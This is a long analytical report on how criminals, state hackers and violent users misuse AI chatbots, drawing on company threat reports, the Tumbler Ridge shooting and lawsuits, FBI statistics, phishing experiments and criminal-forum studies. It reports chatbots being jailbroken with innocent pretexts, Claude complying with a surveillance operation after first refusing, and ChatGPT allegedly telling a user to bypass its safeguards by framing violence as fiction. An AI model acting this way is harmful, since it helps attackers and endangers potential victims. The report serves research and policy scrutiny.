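Anthropic draws a broader conclusion, that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". In its summary of the report, the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop wrote that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. The published cases only partly support this. The Russian group was a state espionage operation, the ShinyHunters criminals belonged to an established scene, and two members of a Chinese group were computer students, one of whom had interned at a security company. None of these attackers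 was a beginner. The cases do show small groups doing work that used to need a large team, and Anthropic says the operators often didn't understand the systems their agents were searching. That's evidence that AI replaces labour and some specialised knowledge. The report can't show how much AI helps novices, because it covers notable cases and leaves out the novices who tried and failed.

### What Google can see

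Google's reports draw on both chat logs and break-in investigations that its security business, Mandiant, carries out for victims. These investigations sometimes turn up AI-written code, including code from other companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly see an attack through the attacker's chats with their models.

Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, said that up to January 2025 hackers were using Gemini mostly to be more productive. That November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported a new phase in which attackers were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". Joyce's summary more cautiously described them as "experimenting with" such malware.

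PROMPTSPY is a program that takes over Android phones. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen, and Gemini returns the taps and swipes needed to reach a goal. Ordinary malware follows instructions its author wrote in advance, so it can fail when a screen looks different from what the author expected.

The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports the first "zero-day" exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The criminals planned to use this one on a large scale to bypass the second step of a login, although they would still have needed a valid password. Google told the software's maker about the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

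Google doesn't think the criminals used Gemini, so it had no logs and relied on the code. The script had the tidy layout and tutorial-style comments typical of a language model, along with an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked for the code. Google also argues that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, which language models are better at noticing than older scanning tools are.

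### Has the claim of "no new capability" held?

The three companies broadly agree that most misuse involves ordinary tasks. Google says in its May report that attackers, like other users, most often use models for research and troubleshooting. The scammers OpenAI describes mostly wanted translations and messages. Coding is more prominent in Anthropic's reporting, partly because Guru and colleagues studied only hackers.

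The companies have changed what they say about how much AI adds to attackers' abilities. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its models gave hackers new abilities, or anything they couldn't have got from public sources. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) said that malicious actors used AI to "scale attacks, lower barriers to entry, and increase sophistication". The statements don't contradict each other, because the first was about particular accounts and the second about attackers in general, but their emphasis is very different.

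| Company | Common uses | Most advanced use | Position on new capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Translation, messages, social media posts, pieces of code | A chatbot that receives scam targets automatically | None found in October 2025; lower barriers and more sophistication by April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Writing malware and hiding it from security software | Agents that attack several victims at once | Familiar kinds of attack, with much less labour, in September 2026 |
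| Google | Research and troubleshooting | An exploit for an unknown flaw, probably developed with AI | First exploit of this kind, in May 2026 |

Whether the claim has held depends on what counts as a new capability. If it means a kind of attack that defenders have never seen, there is still little sign of one. Anthropic says that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique. The attackers used stolen passwords and phishing, and exploited outdated software.

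In some of the 2026 cases, AI gave users help they could not have got from public sources, which was the test OpenAI used in October. The French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in common website software, and it worked on at least four sites. The Chinese group used agents to find several unknown flaws in a major security product, then confirmed them in its own laboratory. Attackers have always looked for such flaws, but no search engine could have supplied these because nobody had published them. A skilled researcher might have found them without AI, given enough time, but the reports can't show whether these people would have.

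The October claim has held up much better for fraud. The scams of 2026 use the same stories as those of 2025, and the main change is that a model can now play thousands of characters at once. This makes fraud cheaper and could still greatly increase losses, which the companies can't easily measure because they don't see the payments.

Anthropic's reports contain the most detailed hacking cases, but its risk framework has no misuse threshold for hacking, unlike OpenAI's and Google's. Anthropic does block some hacking requests on its most capable models.

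### Companies reporting on themselves

Each company decides which cases to publish and benefits from looking vigilant. A company that fears lawsuits or regulation has reason to say that its model added nothing new, while one that sells powerful models or security products may gain from describing attackers as formidable. The reports don't show how much either motive affected their wording.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two Chinese propaganda campaigns. One criticised American data centres for raising electricity prices. The other attacked US tariffs and had links to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest of six categories of impact because most of the posts got little or no response. It still chose to devote the whole report to campaigns against its own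 industry and, in part, against OpenAI itself.

OpenAI's reports in August and October 2026 were also about influence operations, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). This does not mean that scammers had become less active. In its September report, Anthropic spends a long chapter accusing Chinese competitors of copying Claude, and stresses that it found no hacking on its most advanced models.

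The companies publish some things that embarrass them. heise online's *Threat report* notes that AI companies sometimes bluntly describe the effects of their own products. Anthropic admits that Claude complied with a Chinese surveillance operation over many sessions, and that in a related case Claude first refused a request but complied after further prompting. Such admissions deserve more trust than claims that safeguards worked, because the company had a reason to leave them out.

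The best defence of threat reports is that only the AI companies have the logs. In OpenAI's "Date Bait" case, a victim could describe the receptionist but probably couldn't tell that it was a chatbot, and would know nothing about the daily reports. Outsiders can also check parts of some cases. Microsoft published its own report on a method that the Russian spies in Anthropic's report used to attack hotel guests, and the FBI's warning about the fake lawyers doesn't depend on OpenAI's logs.

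Outside checks can confirm that a published case happened, but they can't show what the company left out. A company could fill much of this gap by publishing short descriptions of a random sample of the accounts it bans for fraud or hacking, including routine and unsuccessful cases. The 832 accounts are the closest example so far, but Anthropic selected those for their detail. A random sample would still miss people the company never caught, but it would show how often banned users had done anything more ambitious than asking for a translation.

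## What AI companies do when a user seems to be planning violence

An AI company that catches a scammer can close the account and publish the case months later. If a user seems to be planning a shooting, the company has less time, and closing the account doesn't stop the attack. The company can also tell the police, but they may then send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel. In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to tell the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

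### The Tumbler Ridge case

Over several days that month, Van Rootselaar described gun violence to ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, based on Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and human reviewers examined it. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and some, seeing a sign of real violence, urged the company's leaders to do so, The Standard reported. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

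OpenAI's rule was to report users only if they posed a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. After the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in the account. That may have been fair, since the attack was eight months away. But banning the account meant OpenAI could no longer watch it for signs that an attack was getting closer.

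Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but found this account only after her name became public. The authorities say that on February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured.

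OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. Provincial officials questioned the timing because nobody mentioned the flagged chats at a meeting the next day, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*. In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

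It's unclear whether a report to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. If OpenAI's assessment was right, the police would have learned of a teenager who wrote about shootings but had no definite plan. They could still have visited her, talked to her family and asked about guns in the house.

### What the plaintiffs and OpenAI say

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April. In September, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed 30 more complaints (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, NPR). British Columbia's government sued in California the same month, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026). The victims and families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter.

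The two sides disagree about who decided not to call the police. The September complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but can't yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that Lehane had no part in the decision and that public relations did not affect it. Internal messages could settle the question if the suits get far enough for the plaintiffs to obtain them.

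They also disagree about how ChatGPT behaved. In September the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom and had allegedly advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting violent content as fiction. The magazine did not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). The federal government said the article raised "serious questions" about OpenAI, according to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026).

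If the magazine is right, Van Rootselaar got her jailbreak from ChatGPT itself. Testers who run a fixed list of jailbreaks against a model would miss this failure, because they never ask the model to suggest one.

On December 3, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered OpenAI to make the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats public, except for material such as tactical advice and guidance on making weapons, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI had argued for secrecy partly because of the police investigation, but Corley replied that neither the RCMP nor any British Columbia agency had asked for secrecy, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. According to the new filings, which quote the chats, OpenAI had internal warnings, McQue (2026) reported on December 8 in *How ChatGPT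 helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection*.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits and accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. It says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures don't give a refusal rate, because the total number of prompts is missing, and they don't show what ChatGPT said when it didn't refuse. They may even help the plaintiffs, because 1,800 refusals over a year would be about five a day, and software should be able to find a user like that.

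### When OpenAI calls the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes what happens after the software flags a conversation. Reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on, and a limited number of cases get a deeper investigation with structured criteria. The test for telling the police is still whether there is an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI treats suicide differently, and its earlier policy was to direct suicidal users to professional help without involving the police, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*.

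OpenAI has changed how it applies the rule more than it has changed the wording. Reviewers can now refer a user who hasn't mentioned a target, a method or a time. O’Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. In her letter, written two weeks after the shooting, she dated the work with outside experts on those criteria to "several months ago", so at least some of the change seems to have come before the attack. If OpenAI had applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, it might have reported Van Rootselaar in time.

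After the shooting, OpenAI promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of how sensitive its software should be. But more alerts won't help much unless people read them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages.

In October OpenAI also announced changes to ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). If recent chats show warning signs, it will also apply stricter limits to information that someone could misuse. OpenAI is working on applying those stricter limits to users it believes are under 18, even without warning signs. The limits cover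 information available elsewhere. This is a change for OpenAI, which defended ChatGPT's answers to the Florida State University suspect by saying he could have found them online.

Companies have a lot of freedom in writing these rules. The US Stored Communications Act lets the providers it covers give a user's messages to the police in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but doesn't require them to. Google's long-standing policy for its services similarly says that Google may inform a government agency to prevent a death or serious physical harm, and gives school shootings and bomb threats as examples. US law does require companies to report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it. OpenAI says it made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026.

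#### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or at least 15 a week. It gave no breakdown, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that it gave no earlier figure for comparison. The number therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI reports more users than it did before Tumbler Ridge, how many of them the police investigated, or how many were dangerous. The company plans to start publishing a Community Safety Report in 2027.

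Governments also ask OpenAI for data in emergencies. OpenAI says it received 10 such requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data for one. It received 28 in the first half of 2026.

One referral is public because it led to a conviction. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). He had noted the places she often went and described waiting for her in a car park. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed this to the local police, who arrested him. He pleaded guilty, and a court gave him eight years' probation, including two years of electronic monitoring.

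He had told ChatGPT that he had bought guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her. The case was also easy for OpenAI's reviewers because he had named a victim, a place and a deadline, whereas the looser criteria are meant for people who reveal much less.

### Should a chatbot company have a therapist's duty?

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student in California, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that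 person. Many other states adopted some version of the duty.

The argument for extending the duty to AI companies is that they, too, may be the only ones who know about a threat. Since OpenAI already reviews conversations, the duty could apply only once a human reviewer has seen a serious threat. It would also give the company a reason to act. At present, a company may get bad publicity for reporting a harmless customer, while the harm from staying silent falls mostly on strangers. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it".

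OpenAI denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). A therapist is trained, has a few dozen patients and can assess them in person, whereas OpenAI's reviewers read the messages of strangers. But the reviewers may have a year of someone's private thoughts, which is more than many therapists hear.

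The reference to an identifiable person matters for school shootings. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender in custody had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. The county released him, and he killed a child within a day. The California court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not identified a particular victim. By that reasoning, a company might have to warn the former girlfriend in the Florida case but not the pupils of a school that the user never named. A legislature could give AI companies a broader duty, to call the police instead of warning the victim. Even that would not always prevent violence, since the campus police in the Tarasoff case knew about the threat and released Poddar anyway.

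#### Privacy

People tell chatbots about violent thoughts they would be ashamed to tell anyone else. Some are abused spouses who fantasise about revenge, or patients with intrusive thoughts that horrify them. If they expect the police to read their messages, they may stop talking, and then the chatbot cannot calm them down or suggest help. The Standard reported that OpenAI has said broader alerts could cause unintended harm.

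Therapists made a similar objection to the Tarasoff ruling, and there is some evidence for it. In a 2014 paper, the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states and found that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims raised homicides by about 5%. Dangerous patients may have kept quiet, or therapists may have avoided treating them. This is only one study, and states that passed such laws may have differed in other ways. It also can't show how chatbot users would react, especially since OpenAI already tells its users that it may report threats.

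### Most alarms would be false

People who plan attacks are very rare among a chatbot's users, so even an accurate detector would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that 120 of ChatGPT's roughly 1.2 billion weekly users are planning an attack. The 120 is invented. A detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others:

- True alarms: 0.9 × 120 = 108
- False alarms: 1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 120,000
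- Share of alarms that are real: 108 ÷ 120,108 = 0.09%

If OpenAI sent every alarm to the police, they would investigate more than 1,100 people for each real planner.

Human review helps a lot. For example, reviewers might recognise 90% of the real planners they see and dismiss 99% of the false alarms. A filter that reacts only to more explicit signs might catch just 60% of the planners but wrongly flag only one user in a million.

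| System | Planners found | Planners missed | Innocent people flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad filter alone | 108 | 12 | 120,000 | 0.09% |
| Broad filter, then human review | 97 | 23 | 1,200 | 7.5% |
| Narrow filter alone | 72 | 48 | 1,200 | 5.7% |
| Narrow filter, then human review | 65 | 55 | 12 | 84% |

With the narrow filter and human review, about five in six reports to the police would be correct, but the system would miss almost half of the planners. If each alarm took ten minutes to review, the narrow filter would also need only five or six full-time reviewers, compared with about 500 for the broad filter.

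Reviewers are probably less accurate in practice than in the table. The innocent people whom the software flags are those who sound most like planners, so reviewers may also struggle to tell the two groups apart. A reviewer who dismissed only 90% of the narrow filter's false alarms would pass on 120 innocent people along with the 65 planners.

Even the strictest system in the table would send the police about 77 reports a week, or 1,000 a quarter. OpenAI's figure for the third quarter was "over 200". Its real system may be stricter than any in the table, or it may have far fewer than 120 users planning violence to find.

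A company can also match its response to how sure it is that a user is planning violence. Calling the police on 120,000 people a week would be absurd, but giving them less detail about guns would do little harm. OpenAI's October changes partly follow this approach, since ChatGPT can become more cautious without anyone deciding that the user is dangerous. This would hinder someone who wants information more than someone who already has a gun and needs no help.

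### Moving to another chatbot

Users who fear being reported to the police can switch to a company that monitors conversations less, or run an open-weight model on their own computer. The police would then miss warnings they might otherwise have received.

Van Rootselaar's behaviour gives some support to this objection. After ChatGPT repeatedly redirected her to safer answers in late 2025, she wrote that she disliked the new version and would use other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to OpenAI, as reported by IT之家. She was reacting to the answers, though, rather than to fear of the police. When OpenAI banned her months earlier, she opened another ChatGPT account. The Florida analyst also kept describing his plan to a chatbot whose maker had said publicly that it might report him. Careful planners would probably leave, but a duty to warn could still catch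 people who are impulsive or distressed, or who don't read policies.

### What US states allege

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, the first suit by a US state against the company. The state accuses them of failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous, and of marketing it as safe and reliable, including for children. Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. Eight more state attorneys general sued in October, according to Tech Policy Press. They also allege that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, and that the chatbot assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them.

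OpenAI responded to the October suits by pointing to its protections for young users and offering to work with states on rules for the whole industry. In the private suits over both shootings, it argues that it had no duty to warn anyone. That argument helps less against the states, which mainly object to what OpenAI told its customers. A court could decide that OpenAI never had to call the police about Van Rootselaar and still find that it misled parents about how safe ChatGPT was.

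## Prosecutions, victim complaints and forum studies of fraud and cybercrime

An AI company can read a scammer's prompts but usually can't see whether anyone paid, while prosecutors and victims know where the money went but seldom see the prompts. Criminals' forums show what offenders tell each other about the tools they use.

### Cases that name a chatbot

In an early conviction, the Tokyo District Court gave Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old with no technical training, a suspended sentence of three years in October 2024 for making malware with the help of chatbots. He wanted a program that would lock a victim's files and demand a ransom, and he asked several free chatbots for information and code without saying what it was for. There were no known victims. Hayashi is unusually close to the kind of misuser that refusal benchmarks are designed around, because he lacked knowledge and got some of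 it from a chatbot.

In February 2026 Anthony Jefferson and Lester Brown of Philadelphia pleaded guilty to wire fraud. They had billed Minnesota's Medicaid programme, which pays for care for people on low incomes, about $3.5 million for helping some 230 people find and keep housing, but they hadn't provided the help. When insurers asked for evidence, the two men invented emails and used ChatGPT to write false notes about their clients, according to the IRS's *Fraud tourists plead guilty to Minneapolis Medicaid fraud* (2026). Brown said he had also used ChatGPT to inflate his company's bills, and his plea deal calls for about four years in prison, according to FOX 9's *'Fraud tourists' plead guilty to Minnesota Medicaid scheme*.

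In July 2026 four more men pleaded guilty to defrauding the same programme of about $2.2 million. They too had used ChatGPT to make up records when insurers asked questions, according to the Justice Department's *Four Men Plead Guilty to $2M Minnesota Medicaid Fraud*.

Both frauds began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed, so the offenders didn't need it to steal the money. They used it later to hide the theft. It probably saved them a lot of work, since writing plausible notes on hundreds of clients by hand is slow. A refusal would have been hard to justify, because a request to draft such a note looks like the ordinary paperwork care workers do every day.

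A Virginia case also involves alleged concealment. Prosecutors accuse the brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter of sabotaging US government data after a contractor dismissed them in February 2025. The Justice Department alleges that Muneeb Akhter deleted about 96 databases. About a minute after deleting one that belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, he allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear the system's logs.

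Google has sued a network that it accuses of phishing, or using fake websites to trick people into giving up their details. According to the Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network*, the network allegedly gave its members tutorial videos on how to have Gemini write the code for fake "gift redemption" pages, which they then loaded into the network's own phishing software. This use of Gemini was ordinary web design, and ready-made templates could also have supplied the pages.

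Some cases of "AI fraud" involve no chatbot. In November 2026 a federal judge sentenced a Florida man to prison for using AI-cloning software to impersonate a popular online streamer. He had sold a fake endorsement to the creators of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on an internet joke, and stolen about $260,000 (Phillips, 2026, *Florida man who used AI to impersonate popular online streamer*). He used AI to carry out the deception, whereas in Minnesota AI produced the paperwork after the deception had already worked.

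These cases don't show how common chatbots are in fraud. Wire fraud is a crime with or without AI, so prosecutors don't need to mention a chatbot unless it helps prove something, such as an attempt to hide the crime. The Justice Department wrote of a "burgeoning trend" of AI in health care fraud when it announced the July pleas, but gave no figures.

### How the FBI counts AI-related complaints

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from the public about online crime. In 2025 it received just over a million complaints, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. It labelled 22,364 of them (2.2%) as AI-related, with losses of $893 million (4.3%), according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

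The label means only that the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". IC3's analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add descriptive data, but they usually can't examine the scammer's computer, so the count depends heavily on what victims noticed and chose to report.

This can make the count too low, because a person who receives a fluent email may not know that a chatbot wrote it. It can also make the count too high, because someone who lost their savings on a fake "AI trading" platform would probably mention AI even if the scammers had written every message themselves. Complaints like that could matter a lot, since investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million.

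The share of complaints with the label varies widely between crimes:

| Crime | AI-related complaints | All complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 72,984 | 6.0% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | 23,159 | 2.7% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 24,768 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 191,561 | 0.4% |

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier and asks a company to send money. That crime and phishing both depend on convincing messages, which chatbots write well, yet they have the lowest shares in the table. The most likely reason is that victims see no sign of a chatbot in a good fake email. If so, the label is least reliable for the frauds in which a chatbot would be most useful.

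The FBI makes a similar point about investment fraud but overstates it. It compares the $632 million with total investment losses of more than $8 billion and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the scammers behind the rest of the losses may not have used AI.

The FBI's published numbers also don't add up. Its table of AI-related complaints by crime type adds up to 13,496, which is 8,868 fewer than the reported total, although the FBI says that each complaint has exactly one crime type. The matching table of losses adds up to about $799 million instead of $893 million. The shares above would be higher if the missing complaints belonged to those crimes.

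The figures also can't show a trend yet. IC3 wasn't recording the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so the report's three-year comparison for older victims has no AI figures for those years.

#### Chatbots and cloned voices

The AI label covers several technologies. The FBI describes chat generators that write scripts for romance scams or emails in the style of a company's officials. It also describes cloned voices that imitate a relative in trouble, faked voices in job interviews, and videos in which a celebrity seems to recommend an investment. Fraudsters can combine these technologies in one scam, using a video to attract victims and a chatbot to talk to them.

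Only one of the report's figures comes close to separating them. Victims reported losing more than $5 million in "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a family member in an emergency, sometimes with a cloned voice. The report has no equivalent figure for chatbots, so the $893 million can't be treated as the losses from crimes committed with them.

People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but reported 39% of the losses. Older people also lose more to online fraud in general, so the gap isn't evidence that AI makes them easier to deceive.

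### Do AI-written scam messages work?

Researchers running an experiment know who wrote each message, which they can't establish from a victim's complaint. In 2025 the news agency Reuters and Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, asked six well-known chatbots to write phishing emails aimed at older people. Some chatbots refused at first but agreed once the testers gave an innocent reason. The team sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers in California, about 11% of whom clicked on a link.

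The test showed that ordinary chatbots would write emails that fool some people. It didn't measure uplift, because the volunteers received no emails written by human scammers for comparison. About 12 people clicked, which is too few to rank the chatbots. Clicks also don't measure losses, since a scammer still has to get a password or a payment from the person who clicked.

In 2024, Heiding and colleagues compared click rates for four kinds of email, each sent to a different group among 101 participants. Of those who received generic spam, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% both for personalised emails written by human experts and for emails that an AI system wrote by itself after looking up each participant online. When a person corrected the system's work, the rate was 56%.

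Each group had only about 25 people, so a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 75%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that personalised AI emails work better than generic spam, but weak evidence that they work as well as an expert's.

IBM's security team got a slightly different result in 2023 when it tested phishing emails on a company's employees. The human-written email drew clicks from 14% of recipients, compared with 11% for the one from ChatGPT. But the human email took about 16 hours to prepare, and the ChatGPT email took about five minutes. At that rate, a scammer could produce about 190 AI emails in the time it took to prepare one by hand, so the slightly lower click rate would hardly matter.

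This works only if writing is what limits the scammer. A scammer also has to get past spam filters, find people who haven't heard of the trick, and move the money without losing it to a bank's fraud department. None of these experiments tested those steps.

### What members of criminal forums say

The largest study of how ordinary cybercriminals use AI comes from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which keeps an archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched the archive for words such as "GPT" and "Claude" and found 97,895 relevant threads begun between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They analysed 3,203 of these closely, and one of the three researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions. They later extended the data to July 10, 2026.

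The search deliberately used broad terms such as "model" and "prompt", so the thread count may include conversations unrelated to AI and doesn't measure crimes committed with it. The close reading is more useful than the count.

#### Criminal chatbots

Forum members mostly use the same chatbots as everyone else. ChatGPT appeared in more threads than any other product the researchers searched for, and mentions of Claude rose quickly in early 2026. WormGPT, a well-known chatbot sold without guardrails, never appeared in more than about 25 threads at a time.

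Sellers advertised many such products until late 2024, often claiming to have trained them on criminal material. Other members asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking, but the researchers found no significant evidence that the products had helped anyone learn to hack or build a working tool. The apparent developers of one product shut it down and admitted it was just ChatGPT without restrictions. They said anyone could get the same results with a known jailbreak.

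Hughes and colleagues also describe two smaller studies. Dupont and colleagues read 160 forum threads and likewise found very little successful use of custom-made criminal chatbots. Lin and colleagues found 212 criminal services in 2023, all running on just eight underlying systems. The services could write phishing emails and basic malicious code, so they weren't simply fakes, but their sellers were mostly repackaging models that buyers could have accessed in other ways.

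The market in accounts for ordinary chatbots is more active. Forum members buy cheap premium accounts because they run into usage limits, and scam offers of Claude access have become more common on the forums since January 2026.

#### Who benefits from help with code

Forum members who could already program found chatbots useful for routine work, much as legitimate programmers do. Beginners found them less useful because they couldn't tell which part of a program had failed or what to ask for next.

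Beginners also had a better alternative to writing malware with a chatbot, which was to use malware somebody else had already written. Working scripts for common crimes circulate on the forums, either for sale or free once they have become less effective. An uplift test that gives its control group only a search engine would leave out this option.

From January 2026, members widely adopted Claude for coding, as the software industry did. They used it mainly for the general programming that an illegal business needs. Many announced a finished project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

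#### Small schemes and crowded markets

Forum members used chatbots mainly for low-level money-making schemes, some of them fraudulent. They filled websites with generated text to earn advertising revenue, sold generated e-books and automated conversations with victims of romance scams. Many of these schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of manual work.

AI also hurt some of these businesses. Owners of spam websites lost visitors when Google began to answer searches with AI summaries. Some romance scammers thought potential victims were talking to companion chatbots instead, and those who remained had become more suspicious. As more people automate the same scam, each may earn less, so a large rise in fraudulent messages needn't produce an equal rise in victims' losses.

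#### Guardrails as a business cost

Hughes and colleagues sharply criticize the AI industry, but they conclude that its guardrails work better than they expected. After late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because the model doesn't change, but found them slower and less capable.

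The former Boko Haram members whom Juelich interviewed, by contrast, called the restrictions manageable. Both accounts can be right because the two groups needed different things. A bomb-maker may need one good answer and can spend a day getting it, while a spammer needs thousands of answers every day, so a jailbreak that keeps breaking can ruin the business. A benchmark that records only whether a jailbreak works doesn't measure how long it lasts.

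#### Who is missing from the forums

Anyone can join these forums, so they are a poor place to look for professional criminals or state hackers. The researchers found no credible account of a member using a language model to discover a new software flaw. In 2026, Google and Anthropic both reported attackers who had previously unknown software flaws, but those attackers probably don't discuss their work on public forums. Large scam centres, which train their own staff, probably don't either.

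People who have found a profitable method also have good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that useful criminal tools have normally led to tutorials and a resale market on these forums, and that they saw neither for AI agents. Their argument is reasonable for small-time offenders but much weaker for organised groups, which have no need to sell their methods to strangers.

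Their advice to governments and industry is "don't panic". Within a few months of their data ending, several government agencies sounded much more worried.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

On November 3 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that AI was helping people find software flaws much faster, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them.

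Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This does not quite contradict the earlier statement, because an annual report takes time to prepare and attackers can use AI with stolen passwords as well as with newly discovered flaws.

On December 5 the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean the attackers had an unusually powerful system.

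Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the reports cover unauthorised access by any method.

#### A ready-made attacker

The British and American warnings both concern ARTEX, an open-source tool for penetration testing, in which a company has someone attack its own systems to find weak points. ARTEX uses AI to automate the work, from studying a target to copying its data.

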